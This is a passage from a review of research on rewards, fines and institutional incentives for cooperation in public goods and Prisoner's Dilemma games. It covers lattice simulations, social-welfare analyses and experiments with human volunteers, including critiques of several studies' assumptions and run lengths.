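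*Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2015) gives neither side such an advantage. In every group, rewarding cooperators and rewarding defectors each pay 1 into a fund for their own type. Each fund multiplies the payments by r₂ and divides the total equally among those who paid. A player with no partner of the same type gets the 1 back, while a player with at least one gains r₂ − 1, however many there are. The model also includes unconditional cooperators and ordinary defectors, who neither pay into the funds nor receive anything from them.

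In a large well-mixed population where a fraction x are rewarding cooperators and the rest are rewarding defectors, the cooperators' payoff minus the defectors' is

r/5 − 1 + (r₂ − 1) × [x⁴ − (1 − x)⁴]

The first part is the usual loss from contributing. The second is the difference in rewards, which favours whichever type is more common. When the two types are equally common, this difference is zero, so rewarding defectors win at any r below 5, whatever the reward. At r = 3.5, rewarding cooperators win only if they make up more than about 74% of the population at the start when r₂ = 2, or about 60% when r₂ = 4.

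On the lattice, cooperators who reward did not need to start as a majority. The usual survival threshold of r = 3.74 fell steadily as r₂ rose. At r = 3.5, raising r₂ alone changed the outcome from a population of only rewarding defectors to one of only rewarding cooperators.

Larger rewards help cooperators here because isolated players receive none. On a straight border, both sides find partners in four of their five groups, so the rewards cancel and cooperators keep the lead they already had. But a lone defector inside a cluster of cooperators has no partners, so he receives no reward and earns 15.2 at r = 3.8. The cooperators next to him earn less than that without rewards (12.5) and with r₂ = 1.3 (14.0), but more with r₂ = 2 (17.5). In the simulations at this r, defectors still mixed with cooperators at r₂ = 1.3, although the cooperators' clusters were larger than without rewards. At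 r₂ = 2 the border held and cooperators advanced until no defectors were left.

Cooperators who cluster benefit from both the rewards and the common pot, whereas defectors who cluster can collect rewards but most of them have no contributors to exploit. Rewiring the lattice at random weakened the cooperators' advantage by letting defectors belong to several unconnected groups. With r₂ = 2, defectors who give rewards took over at higher values of r than on the original lattice, but even on a fully random network cooperators survived at some values of r below 5.

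Szolnoki and Perc (2017) noted that below a critical r, defectors take over however effective the rewards are, whereas sufficiently large fines could compensate for any r. Rewards may have this limit because they cancel out on a straight border, where contributors earn more than defectors only if r exceeds about 2.3.

### Why a second analysis disagreed

dos Santos and Peña (2017), in *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations*, analysed the same kind of fund and reached a less favourable conclusion. Their players contribute with some probability z and defect otherwise, joining the fund that matches their choice. Everyone starts with the same z, and evolution proceeds through mutants whose z is slightly different.

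They measured spatial structure by *scaled relatedness*, κ, which expresses how similar neighbours are after allowing for competition between them. It is zero in a very large well-mixed population and about 0.25 on a large square lattice with death–birth updating. Contributing can spread in a population of rewarding defectors only if

κ > (Gr₂ − r) / [(G − 1)r]

For groups of five and r = 3.5, the threshold is 0.11 without rewards, so contributing spreads on the lattice. The threshold rises to 0.46 at r₂ = 2, and contributing can no longer get started. Rewards thus make it harder for cooperation to invade, but also harder for defection to invade once everyone contributes.

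Still, spatial structure usually helped cooperation. At r = 4.5 and r₂ = 4.5, contributing spread only if z started above 53% in a well-mixed population, compared with 25% on the lattice. But at r = 1.1 and r₂ = 8, the lattice raised the required starting value from 61% to 63%. Dos Santos and Peña confirmed these predictions with simulations of 400 players.

This reversal occurs because defecting can benefit one's neighbours. Suppose a player has three contributing co-players and one defecting co-player. If she also defects, the lone defector gains a partner and therefore a reward of r₂ − 1. The three contributors keep their own reward because they still have one another. Her four co-players together lose 4r/5 from the common pot, so they gain overall if r₂ − 1 exceeds 4r/5. At r = 1.1 and r₂ = 8, they gain 7 and lose 0.88. At r = 3.5, they gain overall only if r₂ exceeds 3.8, well above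 the rewards of up to 2 in the lattice snapshots.

The two studies differ in several assumptions at once:

| | Lattice simulations, 2015 | Mathematical model, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies | Always contribute or always defect | Contribute with a certain probability |
| Starting state | Many players of every type | Everyone alike, then rare mutants |
| Selection | Strong | Weak, because mutants differ little from the rest |
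| Groups per player | Five | One |

The starting state probably matters most. Szolnoki and Perc began their main runs with a quarter of the players as rewarding cooperators, so some were bound to be near each other. A single rewarding cooperator would almost certainly fail on their lattice too. At r = 3.5 and r₂ = 2, she would earn −1.5 while each neighbouring defector earned 6.4, and a larger reward would widen the gap. Both studies therefore imply that rewards hinder a lone cooperator and help cooperators who are already common. The studies differ mainly in which case they use to test whether cooperation can evolve.

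The strategy set and the strength of selection explain why clusters cannot sustain cooperation in the 2017 model. When everyone contributes with nearly the same probability, there are no solid blocks of contributors whose borders rewards could strengthen. On the 2015 lattice, players are either full contributors or full defectors and respond strongly to payoff differences, so a cluster that forms by chance can expand. Nobody has changed these assumptions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

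*Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* supports the more favourable view of how spatial structure affects rewards between individuals. In its model, players could reward cooperators, defectors, everyone or no one. Cooperation and the rewarding of cooperators evolved if similar players tended to meet or if players could learn how others rewarded. In most cases, selection worked against rewarding defectors.

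The dispute over reward funds does not settle whether unconditional cooperators can survive. On the 2015 lattice, they and ordinary defectors both died out whenever r₂ exceeded 1, but only because the funds excluded them. Paying into a fund never lowered a player's own payoff and usually raised it, so players gained nothing by leaving enforcement to others. The 2017 model includes neither unconditional cooperators nor ordinary defectors, and its defectors all reward one another. dos Santos and Peña point out that if players could draw on a fund without paying into it, cooperation would be vulnerable even without antisocial rewards. They leave the effect of spatial structure in that case to future work.

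## Simulations of an outside institution that chooses whom to reward or fine

Second-order free-riders cannot drive out an outside institution, but the institution still has to decide whom to pay or fine. Money that helps one cooperating strategy can drive out another. In a 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues put unconditional cooperators, defectors, peer punishers and peer rewarders on one lattice and compared 14 ways for an institution to intervene.

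### Four strategies and an institution

The game is the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and each player plays it separately with each of four neighbours. Punishers fine every defector they meet, and rewarders reward everyone except defectors. With β as the size of the fine or reward and γ as its cost, the payoffs in each game are:

| Payoff to | Facing a cooperator | Facing a defector | Facing a punisher | Facing a rewarder |
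|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 + β |
| Defector | 5 | 1 | 5 − β | 5 |
| Punisher | 3 | −γ | 3 | 3 + β |
| Rewarder | 3 − γ | 0 | 3 − γ | 3 + β − γ |

Nguyen and colleagues varied β and γ from 0 to 3, using the same values for punishers and rewarders. The institution added 1 to every payoff of the strategies it rewarded, or subtracted 1 from every payoff of those it fined. It could reward any combination of the three cooperating strategies, or fine any combination of defectors, punishers and rewarders. An institution might fine punishers and rewarders because it regards private punishment as vigilantism and private rewards as bribery.

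The 100 × 100 lattice started with equal shares of the four strategies, and the noise was K = 0.3. Runs lasted 100,000 steps without mutation, and the researchers averaged the results over the last 1,000.

### Paying cooperators and paying enforcers

Paying only unconditional cooperators left cooperation at about the same level as having no institution. Paying punishers, or both punishers and rewarders, raised it most. These differences appeared only when β was much larger than γ. With γ = 0.6, cooperation fell to almost nothing under every policy when β was 0.4 or 1, but when β was 3, the policies that paid punishers preserved the most cooperation.

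The payoffs of a lone defector inside a solid block of one cooperating strategy suggest why. With γ = 0.6 and β = 3, they are:

| Block of | Lone defector | Each player next to him | The same player if the institution pays her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperators | 20 | 9 | 13 |
| Punishers | 8 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Rewarders | 20 | 16.2 | 20.2 |

Even after the payment, the defector earns 7 more than the unconditional cooperators around him, so they will copy him. Punishers already earn slightly more than he does without the payment, and clearly more with it. The payment barely raises rewarders to his level, because nobody fines him. At β = 1, he earns 16 among punishers and 20 among either of the other two types, which is more than any of his neighbours would earn with the payment.

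Paying punishers, alone or together with rewarders, drove unconditional cooperators to extinction. A paid punisher gains 1 in every game and loses γ only in games against defectors. If γ is below 1, she always earns more than an unconditional cooperator would in the same place, so cooperators no longer benefit from leaving the fining to her. When the institution also pays unconditional cooperators, they regain their usual advantage of not paying for fines, which probably explains why including them lowered cooperation.

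Nguyen and colleagues make conflicting claims about paying only punishers. They rank this policy among the best for cooperation, and the cooperation levels over time support that ranking, since at β = 3 it is one of the three best policies. But they later call it "particularly ineffective at promoting cooperation", based on a map of surviving strategies where the policy produces a large area with only punishers and defectors. Unconditional cooperators are missing from that area, but the punishers in it cooperate too.

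The size of the payment also matters. In the study's well-mixed analysis, paying unconditional cooperators 1 drew most populations towards cooperation. The diagrams for that case show a continuous line of equilibria between cooperators and defectors, which the equations allow only if defecting gains exactly 1 in every encounter, so the payment cancels the entire gain from defecting. On the lattice, defecting against a cooperator gains 2, so a payment of 1 offsets only half of the gain. This small subsidy to unconditional cooperators failed on the lattice, but a larger one might work.

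### Fining defectors

Fining defectors alone produced more cooperation than any other fine. Fining punishers and rewarders but not defectors nearly eliminated cooperation, since both cooperate and also restrain defectors.

Unconditional cooperators survived over a large part of the parameter range only when the institution fined defectors. They survived mainly where γ was too high for most enforcers, alongside defectors or both defectors and punishers. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the institution's fine makes cooperation viable without help from peers.

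On this lattice, though, as in the analysis of regular networks, only payoff differences matter. Fining defectors therefore has the same effect on who copies whom as rewarding all three cooperating strategies, and rewarding unconditional cooperators alone is equivalent to fining everyone else. Unconditional cooperators benefit when their payoff improves relative to that of defectors, which either a reward or a fine can achieve. Consistent with this, the survival maps show that rewarding unconditional cooperators also preserved them over "an appreciable area".

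The reported cooperation levels fit this equivalence less well. According to the text, paying only unconditional cooperators leaves cooperation at the baseline, while every fine that includes defectors raises it well above the baseline. But fining defectors, punishers and rewarders together should give the same result as paying only unconditional cooperators, so at least one of the two statements must be too strong.

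Defectors survived in every state, with or without an institution, partly because the peer fines were not very large. Without an institution, a lone defector among punishers earns less than its neighbours only if β exceeds 2.75 + γ/4, and the study tested β only up to 3. Defectors could also exploit unconditional cooperators and rewarders, who never fine anyone. By contrast, large enough fines eliminated defectors in the public goods simulations with peer punishers.

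### Runs that may have ended too soon

Cooperation was still falling when some of these runs ended. Cooperators initially filled 75% of the lattice. With γ = 0.6 and β = 3, every curve declined throughout, and even the best fining policy preserved less than a third of the initial cooperation. An average over the last 1,000 steps of such a run may therefore not be close to the population's final state.

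The study also does not define a step. If a step is one player's attempt to change strategy, each player gets only ten attempts on average in 100,000 steps. The policies hardly differed for the first 20,000 steps, which would fit this reading.

It is uncertain whether unconditional cooperators can survive beside fined defectors in the long run. Once the enforcers have died out, β and γ no longer affect anyone's payoff. Yet when defectors were fined, they took over the lattice at γ = 0.6 and β = 1, while at higher costs both cooperators and defectors remained when the runs ended. Either the outcome depends on which strategy dies out first, or some of these runs were too short. Longer runs with only cooperators and fined defectors would help settle the question.

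A lattice of 10,000 players is also small enough that strategies could die out by chance, as they did in the pool-punishment simulations. The thresholds do not carry over to the public goods game, because players here meet only in pairs. In both games, however, an institution that pays enforcers more than their enforcement costs removes the advantage of second-order free-riding, because this result follows from how imitation works.

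### From rewards to fines as cooperation spreads

An institution can also change its policy as the population changes. Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) studied this in *First carrot, then stick*, using the public goods game with only unconditional cooperators and defectors. Like the authority that Sasaki and colleagues studied, their institution has a fixed budget per player. Within each group, it divides this budget among the contributors as a reward or among the defectors as a fine.

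The institution's money has the most effect on each player when few players share it. The institution should therefore reward contributors while they are in the minority and fine defectors once contributors are in the majority.

Chen and colleagues proved that in a well-mixed population, switching abruptly from rewards to fines works better than switching gradually. If rewards and fines are equally effective per unit spent, the best time to switch is when half the population cooperates, whatever the budget or the synergy factor. If fines are more effective, the institution should switch earlier.

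Their formulas also show that switching between rewards and fines reduces the incentive needed. With r = 2 and groups of five, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.6. Fines alone must reach 0.6 per player before cooperation can start in a population of defectors, and rewards alone must reach 0.6 before everyone can end up cooperating. With the switch, about 0.31 is enough. Wang and colleagues found that a constant incentive was cheapest on regular networks, but they treated rewards and fines as separate schemes.

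On a 100 × 100 lattice, the institution applied the rule locally, according to how many players in each group contributed. Chen and colleagues started from one cooperator in the centre, again with r = 2:

- With rewards of 0.22 per player, small clusters of cooperators spread across the lattice but remained mixed with defectors.
- With fines of 0.75, the cooperator grew into a compact cluster that eventually covered everything.
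- With 0.22 and the switch, small clusters spread as they did under rewards. Where contributors became a local majority, fines took over and the clusters expanded until no defectors were left.

The researchers call the last phase a "booster stage". It combines the effects of rewards, which scatter cooperators quickly, and fines, which close the gaps between them. Adaptive rewarders and punishers differed in the same way.

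Fines also keep defectors out more cheaply. When a single defector appeared in a cooperating population, removing it cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more with rewards than with fines or the switching policy. This is an extreme case of Oliver's comparison, since almost everyone contributes.

These results held with larger neighbourhoods, a different imitation rule, and errors by players or the institution. They also held when every player was charged an equal share of the budget, because this lowers all payoffs by the same amount. With a large enough budget, unconditional cooperators survive without defectors. With a smaller budget spent only on rewards, both can survive. However, the model leaves out enforcers, so it cannot show whether the institution would protect unconditional cooperators from competition with them.

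### Incentives for keeping an agreement

Fines and rewards can also depend on whether players keep a promise. In Flores and Han (2024), *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, players first decide whether to sign an agreement to contribute. The agreement takes effect if enough group members sign. The institution then either fines signatories who don't contribute or rewards those who do, again dividing a fixed budget among the recipients.

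A strategy specifies whether a player signs the agreement, whether they contribute if it takes effect, and whether they contribute if it does not. This gives eight strategies, which started in equal numbers on a 100 × 100 lattice with K = 0.1. Two of them always contribute, one signing the agreement and the other not.

Even without fines or rewards, the agreement helped cooperation when it required three signatures in a group of five. At this threshold, some survivors signed and contributed only when the agreement took effect, while others refused to sign and contributed only when it did not. Each could exploit the other, so both survived. They did better than unconditional defectors at lower values of r, because they stopped contributing in some of the groups where defectors would have exploited them. At other thresholds, cooperation was about the same as in the ordinary game.

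A defector can avoid fines by not signing. This matters less if all five members must sign, because one refusal then prevents the agreement and conditional signatories contribute nothing for the defector to exploit. Strong fines and high thresholds therefore produced the most cooperation. When fines were small, thresholds of three or four allowed some cooperation to survive at a lower r.

With a threshold of five and small fines, cooperation survived even at r = 1.1, through another cycle:

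- signatories who defect replace conditional signatories
- conditional signatories replace defectors who do not sign
- defectors who do not sign replace signatories who defect, because they avoid the fine

A large enough fine eliminates the signatories who defect, which breaks the cycle and leaves only the conditional signatories.

Rewards worked about equally well at every threshold, because players had to sign and contribute to receive them. However, with a threshold of two and a budget of 0.1 per player, signatories survived only when r was below 4. When r was above 4, players who did not sign replaced them, and cooperation dipped because the new contributors received no rewards.

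Flores and Han found that conditional strategies were essential under fines, while unconditional cooperators became more viable when rewards were large. The conditional players contribute but don't pay for enforcement, so they are second-order free-riders in the broad sense. However, they stop contributing when the agreement fails, which protects them. The high cooperation under fines is therefore poor evidence that unconditional cooperators can survive.

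### Networks with highly connected players

On a *scale-free network*, most players have few links and a small number of hubs have very many. An institution may want to pay hubs more because more players can copy them.

Cimpeanu, Santos and Han (2023), in *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?*, tested several ways of choosing whom to reward in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Depending on the rule, the institution paid cooperators when cooperation was rare in the whole population, when it was rare among a cooperator's own neighbours, or when a cooperator had many links. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector facing a cooperator earned 1.8, and all other payoffs were zero.

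Small payments spread over many cooperators could leave more defectors than no payments. The payments kept isolated cooperators alive in areas full of defectors, where they provided income for their neighbours. The defectors could then invade larger groups of cooperators that would otherwise have resisted them. In some runs, cooperation rose and fell repeatedly, and the institution had to keep paying.

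The risk depended on *clustering*, which is how often a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. When players always copied their most successful neighbour, the harm occurred mainly on networks with little clustering. Under the Fermi rule it also occurred on highly clustered networks, but the cheapest effective policies on those networks still cost at least ten times less.

Paying only hubs avoided the harm when players copied their best neighbour, but influencing the hubs took very large payments. Under the Fermi rule, a policy that used information about each cooperator's neighbours could produce the largest gains at the lowest cost, but it could also do the most damage if the institution chose the wrong threshold or amount.

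Cimpeanu and colleagues stopped the runs after 75 rounds, or 500 with the Fermi rule, partly because long cycles would have made the policy too expensive. Stopping then is reasonable for comparing budgets, but it provides weaker evidence about which strategies survive in the long run. Still, the study gives a clear case in which subsidising unconditional cooperators reduces their number.

Such networks complicate the public goods game because a hub belongs to many groups and contributes to all of them. In *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments*, Chen and Perc (2014) gave each group a budget proportional to its size and varied how much went to well-connected members. For example, if a group's two contributors have ten links and two links, an equal division gives each half of the reward, while a division in proportion to links gives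 the better-connected one 83%.

At r = 1 with a moderate budget, equal division worked best. Rewarding hubs more helped them cooperate but left contributors with few links earning less than defectors, so defectors survived. At r = 2, extra rewards for hubs could lead to full cooperation, because the hubs did well enough to spread cooperation to everyone else.

The best distribution of fines depended on how players judged success. If they compared total payoffs, fining defecting hubs more heavily worked better at r = 2. If they divided payoffs by the number of links, fining hubs less worked better at r = 3. Most players have few links, and concentrating fines on hubs left most of the other defectors unpunished. Chen and Perc found full cooperation, full defection and mixtures of the two, depending on r and the budget. As in the other studies of institutional budgets, no enforcers competed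 with the unconditional cooperators.

### When more cooperation leaves people worse off

Most of these studies judge a policy by how many players cooperate or how much the institution spends. *Social welfare* is the sum of everyone's payoffs minus the institution's spending. Han, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in the review *Cooperation versus social welfare* that social welfare should be the main objective, because the costs of maintaining cooperation can outweigh its benefits.

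In a public goods game with five players and r = 3.5, each contribution adds 2.5 to the group's total payoff. A peer fine of 0.6 that costs 0.2 to impose removes 0.8 from that total. If it takes four such fines per round to keep one player contributing, the group loses 3.2 to gain 2.5. A peer reward with the same cost and value adds 0.4, so it raises the total even if it changes nobody's behaviour.

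In the models in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024), peer punishment often promoted cooperation better than peer reward, especially when incentives were large relative to their cost, but peer reward was better for welfare. Institutional rewards also produced positive welfare over a much wider range of conditions than fines that achieved similar cooperation. Moderate incentives often did better than the largest ones.

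In the four-strategy lattice, raising cooperation again conflicted with raising welfare. Paying punishers was one of the most effective ways to raise cooperation, but punishers destroy some of the payoff that cooperation creates. Nguyen and colleagues found that rewarders were better for welfare, and that fining rewarders reduced welfare about twice as much as fining punishers. Paying unconditional cooperators did not improve welfare either.

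Paying all three cooperating strategies and fining defectors have the same effect on imitation but different effects on welfare. A payment costs the institution 1 for every 1 the player receives, so the transfer itself leaves welfare unchanged. A fine costs the institution 1 and the defector another 1. If everyone defects and earns 1 per game, fines reduce welfare to −1 per player per game, whereas the reward policy leaves it at 1. Nguyen and colleagues recommend prioritizing fines on defectors, but by their own measure of welfare, paying every cooperating player would achieve the same cooperation without this loss. It would also cost the institution less when defectors are in the majority.

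In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025) simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma with only cooperators and defectors on a 100 × 100 lattice. The institution paid cooperators according to how many of their neighbours cooperated. Under one such rule, a payment of about 2.6 kept cooperation above 90% at the lowest cost, whereas about 3.0 gave the highest welfare. The institution spent more at 3.0, but this money went to players and so did not count as a loss.

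In the well-mixed model of *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen and colleagues let each unit of spending change the recipient's payoff by more or less than one unit. If players receive less than the institution spends, large rewards can increase cooperation while reducing welfare. With strong selection, the reward that maximised welfare was either zero or close to the amount that cancels a cooperator's disadvantage. The best fine was usually zero. In simulations, a positive fine typically maximised welfare only when the benefit of cooperating was exceptionally large, such as 25 times its cost.

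The same study proved that, with 100 players and equally efficient incentives, rewards give at least as much welfare as fines of the same size whenever each unit spent changes a payoff by about 0.09 or more, which is a very low threshold.

The result about the best reward is harder to interpret, because the study adds up welfare only while cooperators and defectors are both present. When a reward exactly cancels the cooperators' disadvantage, the two types earn the same and the population takes a long time to become uniform, so welfare adds up for longer. With 100 players, strong selection and no money lost in transfer, the total at this reward is about 1.7 times the total at a slightly larger one. But the larger reward makes cooperators more likely to take over, and the calculation leaves out the welfare they would produce afterwards.

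## Experiments and field studies with people

Simulated players are programmed to keep one strategy until they copy a neighbour's, but people can respond to a free-rider, hold a grudge or change their minds. Experiments with volunteers can show whether people pay for rewards and fines, and whether contributors who leave rewarding and fining to others earn more. A few also test whether a network helps cooperation. But no experiment can show a strategy going extinct, because a volunteer who has stopped punishing can always start again.

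### Paying to punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) found that players fined free-riders heavily, even though doing so cost them money and brought no material benefit. The further a player's contribution fell below the group's standard, the larger the fines. Follow-up experiments found that cooperation flourished when players could punish and broke down when they could not. Anger at free-riders appeared to drive the punishment.

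Under the payoffs in Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), *Positive interactions promote public cooperation*, a contributor who punishes a free-rider earns less than one who doesn't. Each member of a group of four receives 20 units per round and decides how many to contribute, with r = 1.6. A punisher pays 4 units to fine another member 12. If three members contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the contributors end the round with 24 units each and the free-rider with 44. The free-rider would have had 32 by contributing everything, so a single fine cancels the gain of 12. The contributor who imposes the fine ends with 20 units, while the other two keep their 24.

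If the fine persuades him to contribute in the next round, the other three each gain 8 units. The punisher then recovers her 4 units and makes a profit. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, used analysis and simulation to show that much of the experimental evidence for punishment comes from situations like this, where punishers can expect a net benefit. The two contributors who did not punish gain more than she does, so second-order free-riding is still more profitable. But if she expects nobody else to punish, she is better off punishing than letting the free-riding continue. A player following the Fermi rule would only compare her 20 units with the others' 24 and probably copy one of them.

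Other experiments also suggest that players do better when they leave punishment to others. *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments* (Li, Jusup and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which the most successful players refused to punish, even where punishment was effective.

The experiment in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* isolated the second-order problem. One member of a group of four could steal half the money of each of the other three. If at least one victim paid to reclaim it, all three got their money back, so two of them could recover their losses for free. In the last 15 of the 30 rounds, the thief also paid a penalty, which was the same however many victims paid, as in the lattice model of pool punishment. The paper concludes that a taste for punishing, monetary incentives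 and tacit coordination among the victims all promoted cooperation.

### Rewards in groups that stay together

Rand and colleagues compared punishment with reward. They recruited 192 people from Boston-area colleges, who stayed in the same groups for 50 rounds without knowing in advance how many rounds there would be. After each round, members of some groups could reward or punish each of the others individually. A reward cost the giver 4 units and gave the recipient 12.

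| Option after each round | Groups | Groups that reached full contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 |
| Punish | 10 | 8 |
| Reward | 11 | 8 |
| Punish or reward | 11 | 9 |

Average contributions were about equally high under the three kinds of incentive, but groups that could reward earned more. The lowest-earning group in the reward treatment earned more than the highest-earning group in the punishment treatment. The design partly explains this. If all four members reward one another, each pays 12 units and receives 36, which adds 24 to the 32 from full contribution. Relative to the most they could have earned, groups in the three treatments did equally well.

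When players could both reward and punish, groups that more often rewarded average and above-average contributors also contributed more. How often they punished low contributors made no measurable difference. This is a correlation among ten groups, although it held after Rand and colleagues controlled for each group's first-round contributions.

Rewards worked much better here than the lattice simulations would suggest. At r = 2.0, steady rewards removed defectors from the lattice only if a reward cost the giver less than 5% of its value. Here r was lower and a reward cost a third of its value, yet contributions stayed high.

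A likely reason is that the volunteers, unlike lattice rewarders, could choose whom to reward. A player who accepts a reward without returning it earns 12 units from the exchange rather than 8, but the giver sees this and can stop. Rewarding became more common over the 50 rounds. Rand and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which players' identities were shuffled every round and rewarding declined. Rewarding also did better in Szolnoki and Perc's simulations when only players who rewarded others could receive rewards.

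Some second-order free-riders remained. In four of the groups that could only reward, everyone eventually contributed fully, but some rewards were still not given. Contributors who sometimes skip a reward to save its cost can therefore last alongside rewarders, as unconditional cooperators do on the lattice. The comparison is weak, though, because these people gave most of the rewards they could, while unconditional cooperators never give any.

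People can also contribute heavily to a common project that is not worth having. In *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, volunteers contributed more to an inefficient public good when they could reward one another and their identities stayed fixed. They understood that it was inefficient, but apparently contributed because they expected rewards in return.

### Fines for people who contribute

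In most lattice models, punishers never fine contributors, but people do. In Rand and colleagues' punishment-only groups, members who contributed more than average received fines more often than those who contributed the average amount.

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports public goods experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. Some groups punished only low contributors, while others punished high contributors as much as low ones. In some places, this antisocial punishment of high contributors was strong enough to cancel the gain in cooperation that punishment usually brings. Herrmann and colleagues found more of it in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

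*Human nature the world over not so fast*, a journalist's account of the study, reports that average contributions ranged from 29% in the least cooperative group to 90% in the most cooperative. According to *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment*, students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly took the chance to cooperate, but many in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to punish people more generous than themselves.

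How antisocial punishment affects unconditional cooperators depends on the punishers' motive. If antisocial punishers dislike generosity, they will fine every contributor, including those who don't punish. If they want revenge on those who fined them, they will fine only punishers, which gives second-order free-riders a further advantage. Lattice models of antisocial punishment assume the first motive.

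### When punishment leaves a group better off

Most experiments change only one or two features of the game, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features at once, including group size (2 to 20 players) and the number of rounds (1 to 30). They recruited 7,100 people online to play 360 versions of the game, arranged in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish.

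The researchers ran the study in two waves. The first tested many versions once each, and the second repeated each of 40 new versions 8 to 12 times. Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the maximum in the first wave, and from 74% to 82% in the second.

But punishment usually lowered earnings. On a scale where 0 is the average earnings when nobody contributes and 1 is the average when everybody does, with no money spent on incentives, punishment lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave. The drop in the second wave, from 0.72 to 0.68, was borderline statistically significant. The effect varied widely between settings. In the second wave, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in one setting and lowered them from 0.72 to 0.40 in another.

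Alsobay and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the first wave and used it to predict earnings with punishment in the second. Its predictions depended mainly on these features:

- **Communication.** Punishment worked better when players could chat. This was by far the most important feature, and scrambling the information about it raised the prediction error by 60%.
- **Framing.** In some versions the money started in the common pot and players could withdraw it. This made punishment more effective if they could withdraw any amount, but less effective if they had to choose between all and nothing.
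- **Length.** Longer games helped only when players could chat, and helped less when they could see one another's earnings.
- **Rewards.** Punishment worked better when players could also reward.

The model explained 53% of the variation in the new results. None of the 553 people who tried to forecast them, including 53 academics, did better.

In Alsobay and colleagues' model, the damage a punisher could do per coin spent had almost no predictive value, though they note that the model may have fitted accidental patterns in the data on this feature. In the lattice simulations, the size of the fine relative to its cost often decides which strategies survive. These results do not directly conflict, because Alsobay and colleagues measured group earnings and tested only fines worth one to four times their cost. Communication was the most important feature in their model, but players in the simulations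 never talk.

In *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017) found that a simple message appealing to players' goodwill could keep cooperation high over many rounds without fines.

### Paying for a police force

Sigmund and colleagues compared peer and pool punishment mathematically and predicted that pool punishment would prevail only if it also fined contributors who did not pay for the punishment. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski tested this prediction with 20 groups of five people in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (2012).

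In each round, a player could stay out and receive €0.40, or join and decide whether to contribute €0.50. Contributions were multiplied by r = 3.1. Peer punishers paid €0.50 for each €1.00 fine after seeing who had contributed. Pool punishers paid €0.50 towards a "police" before knowing this, and each payment cost every free-rider €1.00. Some groups had only one kind of punishment and others had both. After ten rounds of the main game, the researchers extended the fines to contributors who did not punish, and the groups played another 15 rounds.

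With peer punishment alone, most players contributed, but in the last ten rounds a majority of the group punished only 27% of the time. The model predicted that punishers would prevail, but a peer punisher with nobody to fine behaves exactly like an unconditional cooperator, so the experiment could not always distinguish the two.

With pool punishment alone, few players paid for the police at first. Once contributors who did not pay also faced fines, payments and contributions rose, and a majority paid in 83% of the last ten rounds. With only six groups, this was not significantly different from 50%. When both kinds of punishment were available, a majority paid in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, which was significantly different from 50%, and peer punishment fell almost to zero.

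Pool punishment was expensive for the players. Each player would earn €1.05 per round if everyone contributed and nobody paid for punishment, but €0.55 if everyone also paid for the police. In the groups with only pool punishment, average earnings fell to about €0.51 after the second-order fine began, not much more than the €0.40 for staying out.

The volunteers did not choose the second-order fine, although the paper's title says that people "prefer" pool punishment. Once the fine applied, a contributor whose four partners all paid for pool punishment would save €0.50 by refusing to pay and lose €4.00 in fines. Even with only one paying partner, refusing cost more than it saved. Traulsen and colleagues describe the pool punishers as trapping one another. In a later experiment that let people move between two punishment systems, they tended to choose the one without second-order fines, especially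 at the beginning.

That later result comes from a summary in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017), which studied what a fund should do when it has too few tokens to punish everyone. The participants, 288 Japanese students in groups of four, played a public goods game for 15 rounds with r = 1.6. Each round, they also received 9 tokens to keep or pay into a punishment fund. The fund took as many tokens as it could from the worst offender, then moved on to the next until its own tokens ran out.

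In the first experiment, each token in the fund could remove one token from an offender. The fund held at most 36 tokens, while a lone free-rider among full contributors earned 44 from the game. The order of punishment therefore mattered:

| Whom the fund punished | Payments into the fund | Contributions to the public good |
|---|---|---|
| Only low contributors | Low | Low |
| Low contributors, then those who paid little into the fund | Low | Low |
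| Those who paid little into the fund, then low contributors | High | High |
| Only those who paid little into the fund | High | Low |

Punishing second-order free-riders before low contributors filled the fund. Few members then refused to pay into it, so most of the money was left for punishing low contributors. The last rule also filled the fund, but it gave nobody a reason to contribute to the public good. Salahshour's model failed in a similar way when the fund spent nearly all its money on fining unconditional cooperators.

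In the second experiment, each token paid into the fund could remove three. Both tested rules that punished second-order free-riders now produced high contributions, whichever group the fund punished first. Punishing only low contributors still worked less well. In both experiments, groups under the better-supported systems did not earn significantly higher profits than groups with a fund that punished only low contributors.

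Both studies support the prediction for groups without a network. Few players support pool punishment if unconditional cooperators are not fined, and removing the cooperators' advantage gives them a reason to start paying. Neither study tests the lattice result that pool punishers can survive without second-order fines, because that result depends on players having different neighbours.

### Punishment among neighbours

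In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, 225 Chinese student volunteers played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 50 rounds with two partners at a time. Some met new partners every round. Others had fixed places on a virtual ring and always played with the same two neighbours, and some of these could also punish.

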